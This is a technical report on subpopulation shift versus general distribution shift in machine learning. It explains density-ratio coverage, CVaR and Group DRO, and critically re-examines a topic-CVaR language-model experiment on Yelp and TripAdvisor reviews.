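# Subpopulation shift and general distribution shift in machine learning, and when robustness to one carries over to the other

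## The two kinds of shift and what robust training promises

Distribution shift is a difference between the data a model is trained on and the data it is later tested or used on. Standard theory assumes that training and test examples are drawn independently from a single distribution, so a model with a low average error on one large sample will probably have a low average error on the next. This assumption often fails in practice. For example, a company might take a language model trained on a broad mixture of text and use it only on restaurant reviews, or a hospital might buy a tumour detector trained on other hospitals' tissue slides but stain its own slides differently.

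The company faces a subpopulation shift, in which the test distribution is a part of the training distribution or, more generally, consists of the same groups in different proportions. Its training mixture contained reviews, but only a few. The hospital faces a general distribution shift, in which the test distribution only partly overlaps the training distribution, so some test data has no counterpart in training. Because the hospital's test data comes from sources absent from training, its shift is more specifically an unseen-domain shift. Researchers call the task of handling such shifts domain generalization.

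Several training methods come with a mathematical guarantee of robustness to subpopulation shift, but the guarantee does not extend to data from unseen sources. Researchers have still hoped that models trained this way would also be robust to general shift, and sometimes the models have been. How much the theory supports this hope depends on exactly where subpopulation shift ends and general shift begins.

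### Coverage and the density ratio

A single inequality marks the border. Oren, Sagawa and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Language Modeling*, use it to describe the test distributions for which they want a language model to work. Let $p_{\text{train}}(x)$ and $p_{\text{test}}(x)$ be the densities of an example $x$ in training and at test, and let α be a number above 0 and at most 1. In a prediction task $x$ stands for the whole example, input and label together. The training distribution α-covers the test distribution if

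$$\alpha\, p_{\text{test}}(x) \le p_{\text{train}}(x) \quad \text{for all } x.$$

An equivalent form makes the meaning plainer:

$$p_{\text{train}} = \alpha\, p_{\text{test}} + (1-\alpha)\, p_{\text{other}}.$$

The inequality implies the mixture when α is below 1, because the difference $p_{\text{train}} - \alpha\, p_{\text{test}}$ is nowhere negative and has total mass 1 − α, so dividing it by 1 − α gives a proper distribution, $p_{\text{other}}$. Conversely, dropping the $p_{\text{other}}$ term from the mixture gives the inequality. So α-coverage means that the test distribution could make up a fraction α of the training data. Equivalently, the density ratio $p_{\text{test}}(x)/p_{\text{train}}(x)$ never exceeds 1/α, so no kind of example can be more than 1/α times as common at test as in training.

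Suppose a training corpus is 10% restaurant reviews and 90% news, and no sentence could belong to both. In a test of reviews only, every review sentence is ten times as frequent as in training, so the largest density ratio is 10 and the test is 0.1-covered. A test of half reviews and half news has a largest ratio of 5, which gives α = 0.2. A news-only test is hardly a shift, with a largest ratio of 10/9 and α = 0.9.

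Now suppose that 1% of test sentences describe hotel bedrooms and that the training distribution never produces such sentences. For these sentences, $p_{\text{train}}(x)$ is zero, while $\alpha\, p_{\text{test}}(x)$ is positive for every $\alpha > 0$. The training distribution therefore doesn't cover the test distribution for any such $\alpha$, even though 99% of test sentences are familiar.

In practice, a large collection of text probably contains some sentence about a hotel bedroom, so the training density there is tiny instead of zero. The test is then technically a subpopulation shift, covered for an α of perhaps one in a million. But the guarantee would apply only if the model did well on every one-in-a-million slice of its training data, which is hard to achieve. The size of the density ratio is therefore usually more informative than whether the test is covered.

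The overlap is between distributions, and Oren and colleagues point out in a footnote that their assumption does not require training and test sets to share any individual example. A new restaurant review that nobody has written before is still a draw from the distribution of restaurant reviews. Coverage is mostly an assumption about where the data comes from, so searching the training set for the test examples cannot settle whether it holds.

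### Mixtures of domains, and how finely to cut them

Many datasets come with labels for their sources, and these allow a coarser version of the definition. Koh, Sagawa and colleagues (2020), in *WILDS*, a benchmark of ten datasets with shifts that occur in real applications, treat all data as a mixture of domains, such as hospitals, cameras or demographic groups. Each domain $d$ has its own fixed distribution $P_d$, and only the weights differ:

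$$P^{\text{train}} = \sum_d q_d^{\text{train}} P_d, \qquad P^{\text{test}} = \sum_d q_d^{\text{test}} P_d.$$

Under subpopulation shift, every domain with positive weight at test also has positive weight in training, so the density ratio never exceeds the largest value of $q_d^{\text{test}}/q_d^{\text{train}}$. Piratla's doctoral thesis, *Robustness, Evaluation and Adaptation of Machine Learning Models in the Wild* (2023), gives the example of portraits from two demographic groups, in proportions 0.9 and 0.1 in training and 0.2 and 0.8 at test. The second group is eight times as common at test, so the training data covers this test at α = 1/8.

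Under domain generalization, the training and test domains are disjoint, and nothing in the set-up bounds the density ratio. The ratio need not be infinite, because two hospitals could in principle produce identical distributions of slides. Koh and colleagues say only that the domains are typically similar, since otherwise the task would be hopeless.

The two kinds of shift can also occur together. In one satellite-image dataset, the test images come from later years than the training images (unseen domains) but from the same world regions (seen domains), and the aim is high accuracy in every region. A domain that is very rare in training is another borderline case, for the reason shown by the hotel bedroom example.

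Which kind of shift occurs depends on how the groups are defined. Piratla remarks that a "domain" makes sense only relative to an application. For chest X-rays, it may be patients of the same age or sex, or hospitals with the same location or scanner. If a hospital contributed no training data, its patients are an unseen domain when grouped by hospital, but a re-weighting of the training groups when grouped by age and sex. Grouping by age and sex covers the new hospital only if X-rays of sixty-year-old women, for example, have the same distribution there as in the training hospitals, and a different scanner is enough to change that distribution.

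Finer labels can also leave some subgroups without training examples. *Guiding Data Allocation for Robust Subpopulation Generalization* (2026) models subpopulation shift with N binary attributes, which define 2^N subgroups, so ten attributes give 1,024. Unless the training set is enormous, some of these will probably be empty, and a test that includes a group with no weight in the training distribution is no longer a pure subpopulation shift. In the extreme case where each patient is a separate domain, every test on new patients involves unseen domains.

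### Conflicting uses of "subpopulation shift"

Current work usually defines subpopulation shift by mixture weights. *Parameter-Efficient Distributionally Robust Adaptation of Tabular Foundation Models under Subpopulation Shift* (2026) defines it as K fixed subpopulation distributions with different proportions in training and test. The phrase also has at least three other meanings in the literature.

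*BREEDS* (Santurkar, Tsipras and Mądry, 2020), a set of image-recognition benchmarks, has the most troublesome use of the term "subpopulation shift", which appears in its subtitle. The benchmarks test models on subclasses that are absent from training. For example, a model learns "dog" from poodles and terriers and must then recognise Dalmatians, which is a general shift as this report uses the term. Santurkar and colleagues know that they are departing from earlier usage, and in a footnote they describe the case where the distributions overlap and only the frequencies change as a milder one that their method could also produce. Treating a result on these benchmarks as evidence about re-weighted groups, or the reverse, confuses the two kinds of shift.

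*Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility* (2025) uses "subpopulation shift" for a change in label frequencies, which is the special case where each class is a group. *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions* (2025) ties the term to spurious features, which correlate with the label in most of the training data but are not what the label describes. In a dataset of celebrity faces, very few men are blond, so a model meant to detect blond hair can do well by detecting gender. The groups are then combinations of label and spurious feature, and blond men are the small group for which the shortcut fails. This usage fits the mixture definition well enough, though it adds a cause that the definition does not need.

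Subpopulation shift is also easily confused with covariate shift and label shift. In covariate shift, the inputs change in frequency while the relation between input and label stays the same. In label shift, the labels change in frequency while the distribution of inputs for each label stays the same. *Transfer Learning under Group-Label Shift* (2025) observes that a change in subgroup proportions need not be either. To see why it may not be covariate shift, suppose that two groups of patients look alike to the model, and that 20% of one group and 60% of the other have a disease. If the groups are mixed 90 to 10, a patient with that appearance has the disease with probability 0.24. If they are mixed 20 to 80, the probability is 0.52. The relation between input and label therefore changes with the proportions, even when the groups themselves stay the same.

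### How average loss hides a bad group

Average-loss training, which the literature calls empirical risk minimization or ERM, chooses the model parameters θ that minimize the mean loss over the training data:

$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{x \sim p_{\text{train}}}\left[\ell(x;\theta)\right].$$

For language models, the loss is the negative log-probability of the text, so ERM is equivalent to maximum likelihood. Each group's weight in this objective is proportional to its size. Suppose training on the earlier corpus of 90% news and 10% reviews could produce either of two models, with the following invented losses.

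| | News (90%) | Reviews (10%) | Average loss | Worst-group loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 1.0 | 3.0 | 1.20 | 3.0 |
| Model B | 1.3 | 1.5 | 1.32 | 1.5 |

ERM selects model A because its average loss is lower on the training mixture of 90% news and 10% reviews (1.20, against 1.32 for model B). Model A's loss is 0.3 lower than model B's on news but 1.5 higher on reviews. On a reviews-only test, model A's loss rises to 3.0 and model B's to 1.5. With two groups, the change in average loss equals the change in a group's share times the gap between the group losses, which here is 0.9 × 2.0 for model A and 0.9 × 0.2 for model B. The closer a model's losses are across groups, the less its average loss changes when the groups are re-weighted. The average loss on the training mixture doesn't show how close they are.

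Researchers found such gaps in real image and text models as soon as they measured accuracy by group. In *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) built a dataset called Waterbirds by pasting photographs of birds onto backgrounds, with most waterbirds on water and most landbirds on land. Only 56 of the 4,795 training images show a waterbird on land. An ERM model reached 97.3% accuracy on average but 60.0% on its worst group. On the celebrity faces, ERM averaged 94.8% but reached only 41.1% on the worst group, which is worse than guessing between two answers. The problem persists in newer architectures. *Parameter-Efficient Distributionally Robust Adaptation of Tabular Foundation Models under Subpopulation Shift* cites ERM's neglect of changed proportions as its reason for adapting large pretrained models for tables in another way.

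### Training for the worst case in a set

Distributionally robust optimization (DRO) replaces the single training distribution with a set $\mathcal{Q}$ of possible test distributions, the robustness set, and minimizes the worst expected loss over that set:

$$\min_\theta\; \sup_{Q \in \mathcal{Q}}\; \mathbb{E}_{x \sim Q}\left[\ell(x;\theta)\right].$$

Everything then turns on the choice of $\mathcal{Q}$. One natural choice is all distributions that the training distribution α-covers, for some fixed α. The worst of them is easy to find. An adversary who wants to raise the expected loss may multiply the density of each example by a weight between 0 and 1/α, with the weights averaging 1. The best plan is to put the full weight 1/α on the examples with the highest losses until they make up a fraction α of the data, and zero on everything else. The worst-case loss is therefore the average loss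 on the worst α fraction of the data, which is the conditional value at risk, or CVaR, a quantity long familiar in finance. It also has a form that suits computation:

$$\text{CVaR}_\alpha(\theta) = \min_\eta \left\{ \eta + \frac{1}{\alpha}\, \mathbb{E}_{p_{\text{train}}}\!\left[\max(\ell(x;\theta)-\eta,\, 0)\right] \right\}.$$

Only losses above the threshold η count. If losses in the table were constant within each group, model A would have a CVaR of 3.0 at α = 0.1, where the worst 10% of examples are all reviews, and 2.0 at α = 0.2, where the worst 20% are half reviews and half news. Model B's values would be 1.5 and 1.4, so CVaR training would select model B at either setting.

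Duchi and Namkoong (2018), in *Learning Models with Uniform Performance via Distributionally Robust Optimization*, study a broader family in which $\mathcal{Q}$ is a ball around the training distribution. Distance is measured by an f-divergence, which penalizes the density ratio's deviation from 1. CVaR is a limiting case. Different penalties emphasize the tail of the losses to different degrees, but under all of them the adversary can only re-weight what the training distribution contains.

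CVaR needs no group labels, which is useful because often nobody has recorded the groups, or privacy rules forbid it. *DORO* (2021) calls this setting "domain-oblivious" when the algorithm does not know even how many groups there are, and distinguishes it from "domain-aware" training, where the algorithm knows which group each example belongs to. But a method that protects every possible subset also protects meaningless ones. *Distributionally Robust Losses Against Mixture Covariate Shifts*, by Duchi, Hashimoto and Namkoong, shows the problem in a toy regression, where a straight line through the origin has to fit two groups. The majority, 85% of the points, has noisy labels, while the minority has none of this noise and follows the opposite slope. ERM fits the majority and leaves an average error of 1 on the minority, against about 0.8 on the majority. CVaR over whole examples puts its weight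 on the points with the highest losses, but these tend to be majority points with large label noise, which no line could fit. Duchi and colleagues instead let the adversary select subpopulations by their inputs alone, so that label noise averages out before the adversary picks the worst one. This helps only against changes in the inputs, and they extend the method separately to cases where an unmeasured variable alters the labels.

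Group DRO takes the other way out and uses known groups. Its robustness set is all mixtures of $m$ named training groups. The expected loss of a mixture is a weighted average of the group losses, and a weighted average cannot exceed its largest member, so the worst mixture is always a single group. The objective shrinks to

$$\min_\theta\; \max_{g}\; \mathbb{E}_{x \sim P_g}\left[\ell(x;\theta)\right].$$

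This is the last column of the table, and Group DRO selects model B. The method, as Sagawa and colleagues set it up, needs the group of every training example but not of the test examples. Its robustness set is much smaller than CVaR's. If every group makes up at least a fraction α of the training data, the training distribution α-covers every mixture of the groups, so CVaR at that α protects all of them and many other distributions. Group DRO gives up this extra protection but avoids most of the fitting to noise. It also depends on someone having identified the right groups.

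### What the guarantee covers

The guarantee itself takes one line. If the test distribution lies in the robustness set, then

$$\mathbb{E}_{p_{\text{test}}}\left[\ell(x;\theta)\right] \;\le\; \sup_{Q \in \mathcal{Q}} \mathbb{E}_{Q}\left[\ell(x;\theta)\right],$$

because one member of a set cannot exceed the worst member. Nobody needs to know which member the test distribution will turn out to be. With model B and Group DRO, any mixture of news and reviews has an expected loss of at most 1.5.

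Even inside the set, the inequality only bounds the robust model's loss and does not compare it with the ordinary model's. On a news-only test, model A still has the lower loss, 1.0 against 1.3. Duchi and Namkoong acknowledge that their method is not guaranteed to beat ERM on shifts less severe than the worst case.

The inequality also concerns expected losses over whole distributions, while training uses a finite sample. Sagawa and colleagues found that this can eliminate the benefit. Their networks were large enough to fit every training example, including those from rare groups, and a model with zero training loss minimizes both the average and the worst-group training loss. On the celebrity faces, Group DRO with standard settings reached 100% worst-group accuracy in training but 41.1% at test, the same as ERM. The two methods differed only when a strong penalty on large weights kept the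 networks from fitting the training data perfectly. Worst-group test accuracy was then 86.7% for Group DRO and 37.8% for ERM.

When a test distribution falls outside the set that robust training covers, any remaining guarantee depends on how it falls outside. Suppose a model is trained with CVaR at α = 0.2 and tested on a distribution that is only 0.1-covered. The original guarantee does not apply, but a weaker one does. If losses cannot be negative, the total loss on the worst tenth of the data is no larger than the total on the worst fifth, so the average on the worst tenth is at most twice the average on the worst fifth. Harsher re-weighting loosens the bound proportionally.

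Robust training gives no guarantee on data without any counterpart in training. Every distribution in a CVaR, Group DRO or f-divergence set gives zero probability to examples that the training distribution never produces, so losses on those examples don't appear in the objective. If the training distribution never produces sentences about hotel bedrooms, a model could output nonsense on all of them without changing its worst-case loss. Suppose such examples make up a fraction ε of the test distribution and the rest follows a distribution in the robustness set, where the worst-case loss is R. The best general bound on the test loss is then (1 − ε)R + εM, where M is the largest possible loss. For classification error, M is 1. With R = 0.15, the bound is 0.235 when a tenth of the test data is new, and 1 when all of it is new, which any classifier satisfies. For a language model's log loss, M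 can be infinite.

Some robustness sets can include distributions with examples that the training data lacks. Wasserstein balls can do this because they measure distance by how far probability mass has to move. Duchi and Namkoong mention them as an appealing alternative but note that tractable versions exist only in restricted cases. Wasserstein balls protect against data that lies near the training data under a distance chosen beforehand, and a new hospital's slides are probably not near the old ones under any distance that is simple to write down.

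If worst-case training over known groups helps on unseen ones, the reason must lie outside the inequality. One possible reason is that the same parameters produce all of a model's predictions, so a model that had to learn restaurant reviews properly may have learned much of what hotel reviews require. Similarly, a classifier that can no longer rely on the background to tell waterbirds from landbirds may do better on new backgrounds. This hope is reasonable, but it depends on what networks learn, and results on other shifts give reason for caution. Koh and colleagues cite image models that withstand artificial corruptions but fail on a newly collected dataset, and a method that improved robustness on a standard vision dataset but consistently reduced it on satellite images.

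## A language model trained on restaurant reviews and news, tested on hotel reviews

In 2019, Oren and colleagues trained language models on a mixture of news and reviews from Yelp, where most reviews are of restaurants. They used a DRO method designed for subpopulation shift, which did better than ordinary training when tested on Yelp reviews alone. It also did better on hotel reviews from TripAdvisor, which they did not consider a subpopulation of the training data. The hotel result is direct evidence that robustness to subpopulation shift can carry over to general shift, but the strength of that evidence depends on how the method works and what the experiment compared.

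### How news made a model worse at reviews

A model trained only on Yelp reviews reached a perplexity of 32 on new Yelp reviews. Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss per token, so the model was about as uncertain as if it were choosing evenly among 32 words. When Yelp made up 10% of the training data and newswire sentences from the One Billion Word Benchmark made up the other 90%, perplexity on Yelp rose to 43, an increase in loss of about 0.30 nats (units of natural logarithm) per word.

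Even an ideal model would pay part of this cost, because it cannot know in advance whether the next sentence is a review. Suppose that no sentence could belong to both corpora and that the model assigns each sentence the probability

$$p_\theta(x) = w\, p_{\text{review}}(x) + (1-w)\, p_{\text{news}}(x),$$

where $w$ is the probability with which it expects a review. Compared with a model that expects only reviews, it loses log(1/w) nats on every review sentence. Maximum likelihood, which is ERM for language models, sets $w$ to the share of reviews in the training data. At $w = 0.1$ the loss is 2.3 nats per sentence. If sentences average 15 words (an assumed length), that is 0.15 nats per word, enough to raise a perplexity of 32 to about 37. The rest of the rise to 43 probably comes from a network with limited capacity and limited training time that spent most of both on news.

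Fine-tuning on reviews would fix the drop in performance, but it requires knowing the test distribution in advance and training a separate model for each one. Oren and colleagues wanted a single model that would work on many unknown test distributions.

### Topics instead of sentences

When applied to individual sentences, CVaR protects too many subpopulations, including meaningless ones. Oren and colleagues illustrate this with a toy corpus of six sentences, two from reviews and four from news, one of which is ungrammatical and extremely rare. Maximum likelihood gives the reviews low probability. But with a small enough α, CVaR over sentences makes all six equally probable, including the ungrammatical one.

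Their method, topic CVaR, lets the adversary re-weight only whole topics. Each sentence belongs to a topic $z$, and the robustness set contains every topic distribution that satisfies the coverage inequality:

$$\mathcal{P}^{\alpha}_z = \{\, p_z : \alpha\, p_z(z) \le p^{\text{train}}_z(z) \ \text{for all } z \,\}.$$

The adversary can make restaurant talk more common and politics rarer, but the proportions of sentences within each topic stay as they were in training. It can't, for example, give extra weight to the strangest sentences about restaurants.

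The topics come from latent Dirichlet allocation (LDA), a statistical method that finds groups of words that tend to occur together. LDA assigns each word of a sentence to a topic, and the sentence then goes to the topic with the highest total probability. The number of topics was 10, which gave stable clusters of sentences with similar meanings. The algorithm isn't given the corpus each sentence came from, so it protects only against changes in the frequency of the topics LDA separates. If LDA put reviews and news in the same topic, the adversary could not raise the frequency of one without also raising the other's.

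### Measuring loss against what is possible

Some topics are harder to predict than others, however good the model is. Suppose the best possible loss is 4.5 nats per word on news and 3.5 on reviews, and a model's losses are 4.6 and 4.2. Its loss is higher on news, so an adversary that uses raw loss puts its weight on news. But the model is only 0.1 nats above the best possible loss on news, compared with 0.7 on reviews.

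Topic CVaR therefore uses an excess loss, which the paper calls a baselined loss:

$$\min_\theta \sup_{p_z \in \mathcal{P}^{\alpha}_z} \mathbb{E}_{z \sim p_z}\, \mathbb{E}_{x \sim p_{x|z}} \left[ \log p_{x|z}(x \mid z) - \log p_\theta(x) \right].$$

The inner expectation is the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the topic's true distribution to the model. It measures how badly the model fits that topic and is zero only when the fit is perfect. DoReMi, a later algorithm for choosing training mixtures, reuses this idea.

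The correction makes a large difference in the idealised mixture above. There the excess loss is log(1/w) on reviews and log(1/(1 − w)) on news, and the larger of the two is smallest when they are equal, at $w = 0.5$. Now suppose the adversary uses raw loss, and an average news sentence is 10 nats harder than an average review sentence, which a few extra words could easily cause. Equalising the raw losses requires log((1 − w)/w) = 10, so the model would give reviews a probability of about 1 in 22,000, far lower than it would under maximum likelihood.

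The true entropy of each topic is unknown, so the algorithm estimates it by fitting a separate bigram model, which predicts each word from the previous one, to each topic. Bigram models are poor language models, but if their estimates are too high by the same amount for every topic, the solution stays the same, because the adversary's weights sum to 1 and the objective only shifts by a constant. Errors that differ between topics, however, change the solution. For example, if context longer than one word helps predict news more than it helps predict reviews, the bigram estimate is too high by a larger amount for news. The model's excess loss on news then looks smaller than it is, and the adversary puts extra weight on reviews.

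### The weight update

Training alternates between the adversary and the model on each minibatch. The algorithm keeps a running average of the loss on each topic. After each batch, it sorts the topics by this average and, starting with the highest, gives each topic the most weight the cap allows (its training share divided by α) until the weights sum to 1. The model then takes a gradient step in which each sentence counts in proportion to its topic's weight divided by the topic's training share.

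The paper illustrates the rule with α = 0.2 and topic losses of 40, 30 and 60. Its printed topic shares of 0.2, 0.8 and 0.1 sum to 1.1, so the table uses 0.7 for the second topic, which gives the same weights.

| Topic | Average loss | Training share | Cap (share/α) | Adversary's weight | Multiplier on each sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 0.2 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 2.5 |
| 2 | 30 | 0.7 | 3.5 | 0 | 0 |
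| 3 | 60 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 5 |

Topic 3 has the highest loss and receives its full cap of 0.5. Topic 1 has the next highest loss and a cap of 1.0, but it receives only the remaining 0.5. Topic 2, which makes up most of the data, receives zero weight. The average loss is 35 on the training mixture and 50 on the adversary's mixture. With many topics, nearly every multiplier is either 1/α or zero, so at α = 0.2 the model trains on roughly the fifth of the data with the highest losses. The other topics are left out until their losses are among the highest.

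This was unstable in practice, so Oren and colleagues made three changes. They set a minimum multiplier of 0.1, so that no topic drops out completely. They computed the running losses with an exponentially weighted average, which gives recent batches more influence. They also never used an α below 0.2, even when a lower value would have suited the test distribution.

### Results on Yelp

Every training corpus contained 500,000 Yelp sentences. The number of news sentences was 500,000(1 − α*)/α*, so that Yelp made up a fraction α* of the whole. There were no news sentences when α* was 1, but there were 750,000 when it was 0.4 and 4.5 million when it was 0.1. The test set consisted of other Yelp sentences. A model that could disregard the news sentences would have had the same test perplexity whichever mixture it was trained on.

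With maximum likelihood training, perplexity on Yelp improved as Yelp's share of the training data fell from 100% to 70%, presumably because the model also learns English from news. When Yelp's share fell below 40%, perplexity rose by up to 10 points. Stopping training at the best validation perplexity on Yelp made little difference.

Topic CVaR matched maximum likelihood on pure Yelp and lost almost nothing at high Yelp shares. At 10% Yelp, its perplexity was 5.5 points lower than maximum likelihood's, which is half of the 11 points that the news had added. It also came close to an oracle version that used the true corpus labels as its two topics and stopped training early. LDA had apparently recovered most of the useful distinction between reviews and news without the corpus labels.

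The guarantee for topic CVaR does not cover this test. The method ran with α = 0.2, so no topic can exceed five times its training share. Yelp reviews made up 10% of the training data, so they can make up at most 50% of the adversary's mixture, however LDA divides the topics. They reach 50% only if the topics separate the two corpora cleanly. A test set made up entirely of Yelp reviews is therefore outside the robustness set.

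In the idealised mixture, the discrepancy would be harmless. The best model there has $w = 0.5$ whether the adversary may raise reviews to 50% or to 100%. Its excess loss is log 2 on either corpus, so a test on reviews alone is no worse than the worst case inside the set. A real network with ten overlapping topics may not behave this way. The 5.5-point gain is therefore an empirical finding beyond the formal guarantee, even without the shift to hotel reviews.

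The correct α is usually unknown, so Oren and colleagues also tested the effect of a wrong one, which raised perplexity by 2 to 3 points, depending on the mixture. Using α = 0.2 for every mixture still beat maximum likelihood when Yelp was scarce, but was about 2 points worse when the training data was all Yelp. At 10% Yelp, every α they tried beat maximum likelihood.

### What happens without topics, and the problem of outliers

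Without the excess loss, the model was still usable but became less robust as the share of Yelp data fell. This fits the calculation above, since news has higher entropy than reviews and equalising raw losses pushed the model towards news. In the idealised model, reviews would have received almost no weight, but the minimum multiplier of 0.1 keeps every topic in training.

Removing the topics made performance much worse. CVaR over individual sentences, at α = 0.2, gave a perplexity above 80 on every mixture, nearly double the 43 that maximum likelihood gave at 10% Yelp. Oren and colleagues attribute the high perplexity to disfluent sentences, which can fill the worst-case group even though they don't resemble any real test distribution. Sentence length may also have contributed. The paper defines a sentence's loss as the sum of the losses on its words, so the worst fifth of the sentences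 would include many that are merely long.

Grouping sentences by topic helps because it averages over such sentences. If 1% of the sentences in every topic are garbled, they stay at 1% of the data however the adversary weights the topics. But an adversary that selects individual sentences at α = 0.2 can raise them to 5% and fill the remaining weight with the next-strangest sentences.

Two years later, *DORO* traced the same weakness in classifiers to outliers. Its first experiment used COMPAS, a dataset for predicting whether criminal defendants will reoffend, with 5,049 training examples. CVaR and a related DRO method had lower accuracy than ERM, both on average and on the worst demographic group. Their accuracy also fluctuated between passes over the data while their training loss fell steadily, which suggests that the problem was the objective, not the optimiser.

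The researchers then cleaned the data. They trained an ordinary model, discarded the 200 examples with the highest loss, and repeated this five times. On the 4,049 remaining examples, both DRO methods became stable and accurate. When the researchers flipped 20% of the labels in the cleaned data, DRO's performance dropped sharply again, while ERM's dropped only slightly. The researchers acknowledge that the cleaning is crude, because it can discard valid examples and keep outliers. A more basic problem is that members of a neglected minority also have high losses, so loss alone cannot distinguish them from mislabelled examples.

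DORO drops a small fraction of the highest-loss examples from each batch and applies CVaR, or another DRO objective, to the rest. On the celebrity faces, with 16 overlapping groups, worst-group accuracy was 53.9% for ERM, 66.4% for CVaR and 72.2% for CVaR with trimming. On a dataset of online comments, the figures were 64.6%, 63.9% and 68.0%, so CVaR without trimming did not improve on ERM. All of these figures are somewhat optimistic, because the researchers used group labels in the validation data to choose the best model.

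*DORO* also found that the best α was far larger than theory suggests. The smallest group of faces made up about 0.8% of the data, yet trimmed CVaR worked best at α = 0.25. A smaller α would formally protect that group, but it concentrates training on fewer and more unusual examples. Oren and colleagues seem to have made the same compromise by keeping α at 0.2 or above, and in both cases the method that worked had no direct guarantee for the group it was meant to help.

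### Why the gain reached hotel reviews

Oren and colleagues tested the same models on TripAdvisor hotel reviews. The models trained with maximum likelihood again got worse quickly as Yelp's share of the training data fell from 70% to 10%, while those trained with topic CVaR got worse much less. Topic CVaR's improvement over maximum likelihood was about 4 points of perplexity, compared with 5.5 on Yelp. A substantial part of the benefit therefore carried over, although the two numbers are not directly comparable, because the same drop in points is a larger relative improvement when the starting perplexity is lower.

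The paper's explanation is that the two kinds of review are similar. Both often mention service, though hotel reviews more often discuss the room and location, and restaurant reviews the food. More recent data suggests the overlap may be larger. *SentimentLens* (2026) extracted 46,565 opinions from reviews of 100 hotels in Sri Lanka and sorted them into six categories. Staff was the most common, at 27%, and food was also in the top three, while location accounted for 12%. These are not the TripAdvisor reviews used in the experiment, but if the proportions are roughly similar, much of what hotel guests write could also appear in a restaurant review.

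Topic CVaR can use this without identifying hotel reviews. If the model has a high excess loss on topics about service and food, the adversary raises the weight on those topics, and the model learns to predict sentences such as "the staff were friendly" wherever they occur.

The idealised mixture suggests an even simpler mechanism. Raising $w$ from 0.1 to 0.5 multiplies by five the probability of every sentence that the model treats as a review, including one about a hotel bedroom. This reduces the loss by log 5, or 1.6 nats, per sentence. At 15 words per sentence, perplexity falls by about 10%. On Yelp, that would lower it from 43 to 38.6, a drop of 4.4 points, which is most of the measured 5.5. On a hotel corpus where a model trained by maximum likelihood had a perplexity of 40, the same change would lower perplexity by 4 points.

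The sentence length is an assumption, and real networks are not ideal mixtures, so the close match with the measured numbers may be partly luck. But the calculation shows that the model could improve on hotel reviews without learning anything about hotels, just by learning to expect reviews more often. Measuring the gain at each word position would test this, but the paper reports the gain only for whole corpora. If the model merely expects reviews more often, the gain should come in the first few words, before the text makes the genre clear, whereas better knowledge of how reviewers write should help throughout the sentence.

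Topic CVaR may not improve predictions for everything in a hotel review. The paper prints three Yelp sentences to which topic CVaR gave a higher probability than maximum likelihood did, and they concern large servings, taste and helpful staff. The three on which maximum likelihood did better concern an accident, an old address and a "wonderful location". Oren and colleagues say that location distinguishes hotel reviews from restaurant reviews. Six examples are weak evidence, but they suggest that the improvement on TripAdvisor came from the content that hotels share with restaurants, and that sentences about location may even have become harder to predict.

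Preprocessing also made the corpora more alike. A program replaced the names of people, places and organisations with category tags, which removed an obvious difference between a review of a hotel in Rome and one of a diner in Phoenix. All models shared a vocabulary made from the 10,000 most frequent words of each corpus. If those corpora included TripAdvisor, as the description implies, common hotel words were in the vocabulary even of models that had rarely or never seen them in training. Both decisions are reasonable because they make perplexities comparable, but they also make the shift milder than it would be on raw text.

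### Hotel reviews on Yelp

Yelp has hotel reviews, so the claim that TripAdvisor is not a subpopulation of the training data holds only if they are too few to matter. *Every Bite Is an Experience* (2021), a study of how to summarise reviews, counted 258,000 hotel reviews and 4.9 million restaurant reviews among the roughly 8 million in Yelp's public dataset. An older release, from 2014, covered Las Vegas among other cities. *Yelp Dataset Challenge* (2016) lists "hotels and travel" among that release's categories and reports that 68.3% of all its reviews were about restaurants. The category name alone doesn't show that the release included hotel reviews. *ItinBench* (2026), which builds travel-planning tests from Yelp data, notes that the similarly named "Hotel & Travel" label refers to airports or train stations, though it also found a separate "Hotels" category.

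Oren and colleagues used a 2017 release of the Yelp data and don't mention removing hotel reviews. If hotels made up 3.2% of that release, as they did of the later one, and the sampling was random, about 16,000 of the 500,000 Yelp sentences came from hotel reviews. They would then be 0.3% of the training data in the mixture with 90% news.

The TripAdvisor test may then technically be a subpopulation shift. If hotel guests wrote the same way on both sites, hotel reviews would be about 300 times as common at test as in training, and the training data would cover the test at an α of about 0.003. The sites differ, so some TripAdvisor sentences probably still have no counterpart in the training data. But that data may well include thousands of sentences about bedrooms and reception desks, so the experiment is a less clean example of general shift than it seems.

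The guarantee still does not cover the hotel test. At α = 0.2, the adversary can raise those hotel sentences from 0.3% to 1.6% of its mixture, far below the test's 100%. The looser bound that applies outside the set is about 60 times the worst-case loss that the method controls, which is too weak to be useful. Whichever kind of shift the hotel test is, its result must come from what restaurant and hotel reviews have in common, or from what the network learned from the few hotel reviews it saw.

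### Fewer passes over the reviews

Each model trained on 30,000 minibatches of 500 sentences, regardless of the size of its corpus. That is 15 million sentences, counting repeats. A model trained only on the 500,000 Yelp sentences therefore made 30 passes over them. (The paper reports 100 passes, which would fit a smaller training set.) When Yelp made up 10% of the corpus, the corpus had 5 million sentences, so the model made only three passes and saw 1.5 million Yelp sentences, a tenth as many as the model trained only on Yelp.

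The rise in perplexity from 32 to 43 therefore combines two effects. News takes up some of the network's capacity, and the network also trains less on reviews. Topic CVaR reduces both effects because it multiplies the weight of reviews by up to 5, so the 1.5 million Yelp sentences can count as much as 7.5 million. Early stopping does not separate the effects because it only prevents overtraining, and the concern here is too little training. The learning rate, number of steps and other settings also came from tuning a maximum-likelihood model on Yelp alone, a much smaller corpus.

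There is some evidence that too little training isn't the only cause of the gap. The maximum-likelihood model improved on Yelp when news was first added to its training data, even though it was already making fewer passes over Yelp. A longer run on the large mixture would have shown how much of the 5.5-point gap remains. If most of it had closed, topic CVaR would still have been useful for learning rare topics faster, but the result would be weaker evidence about robustness.

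### Would balancing have worked as well?

Maximum likelihood on the original mixture is a weak baseline for a method whose main effect is to give reviews more weight. A stronger baseline would be ordinary training with Yelp upsampled to make up half of every batch. This requires corpus labels, which topic CVaR doesn't need. Another baseline could give the ten LDA topics equal weight, which requires no corpus labels or knowledge of the test data. The paper reports neither experiment.

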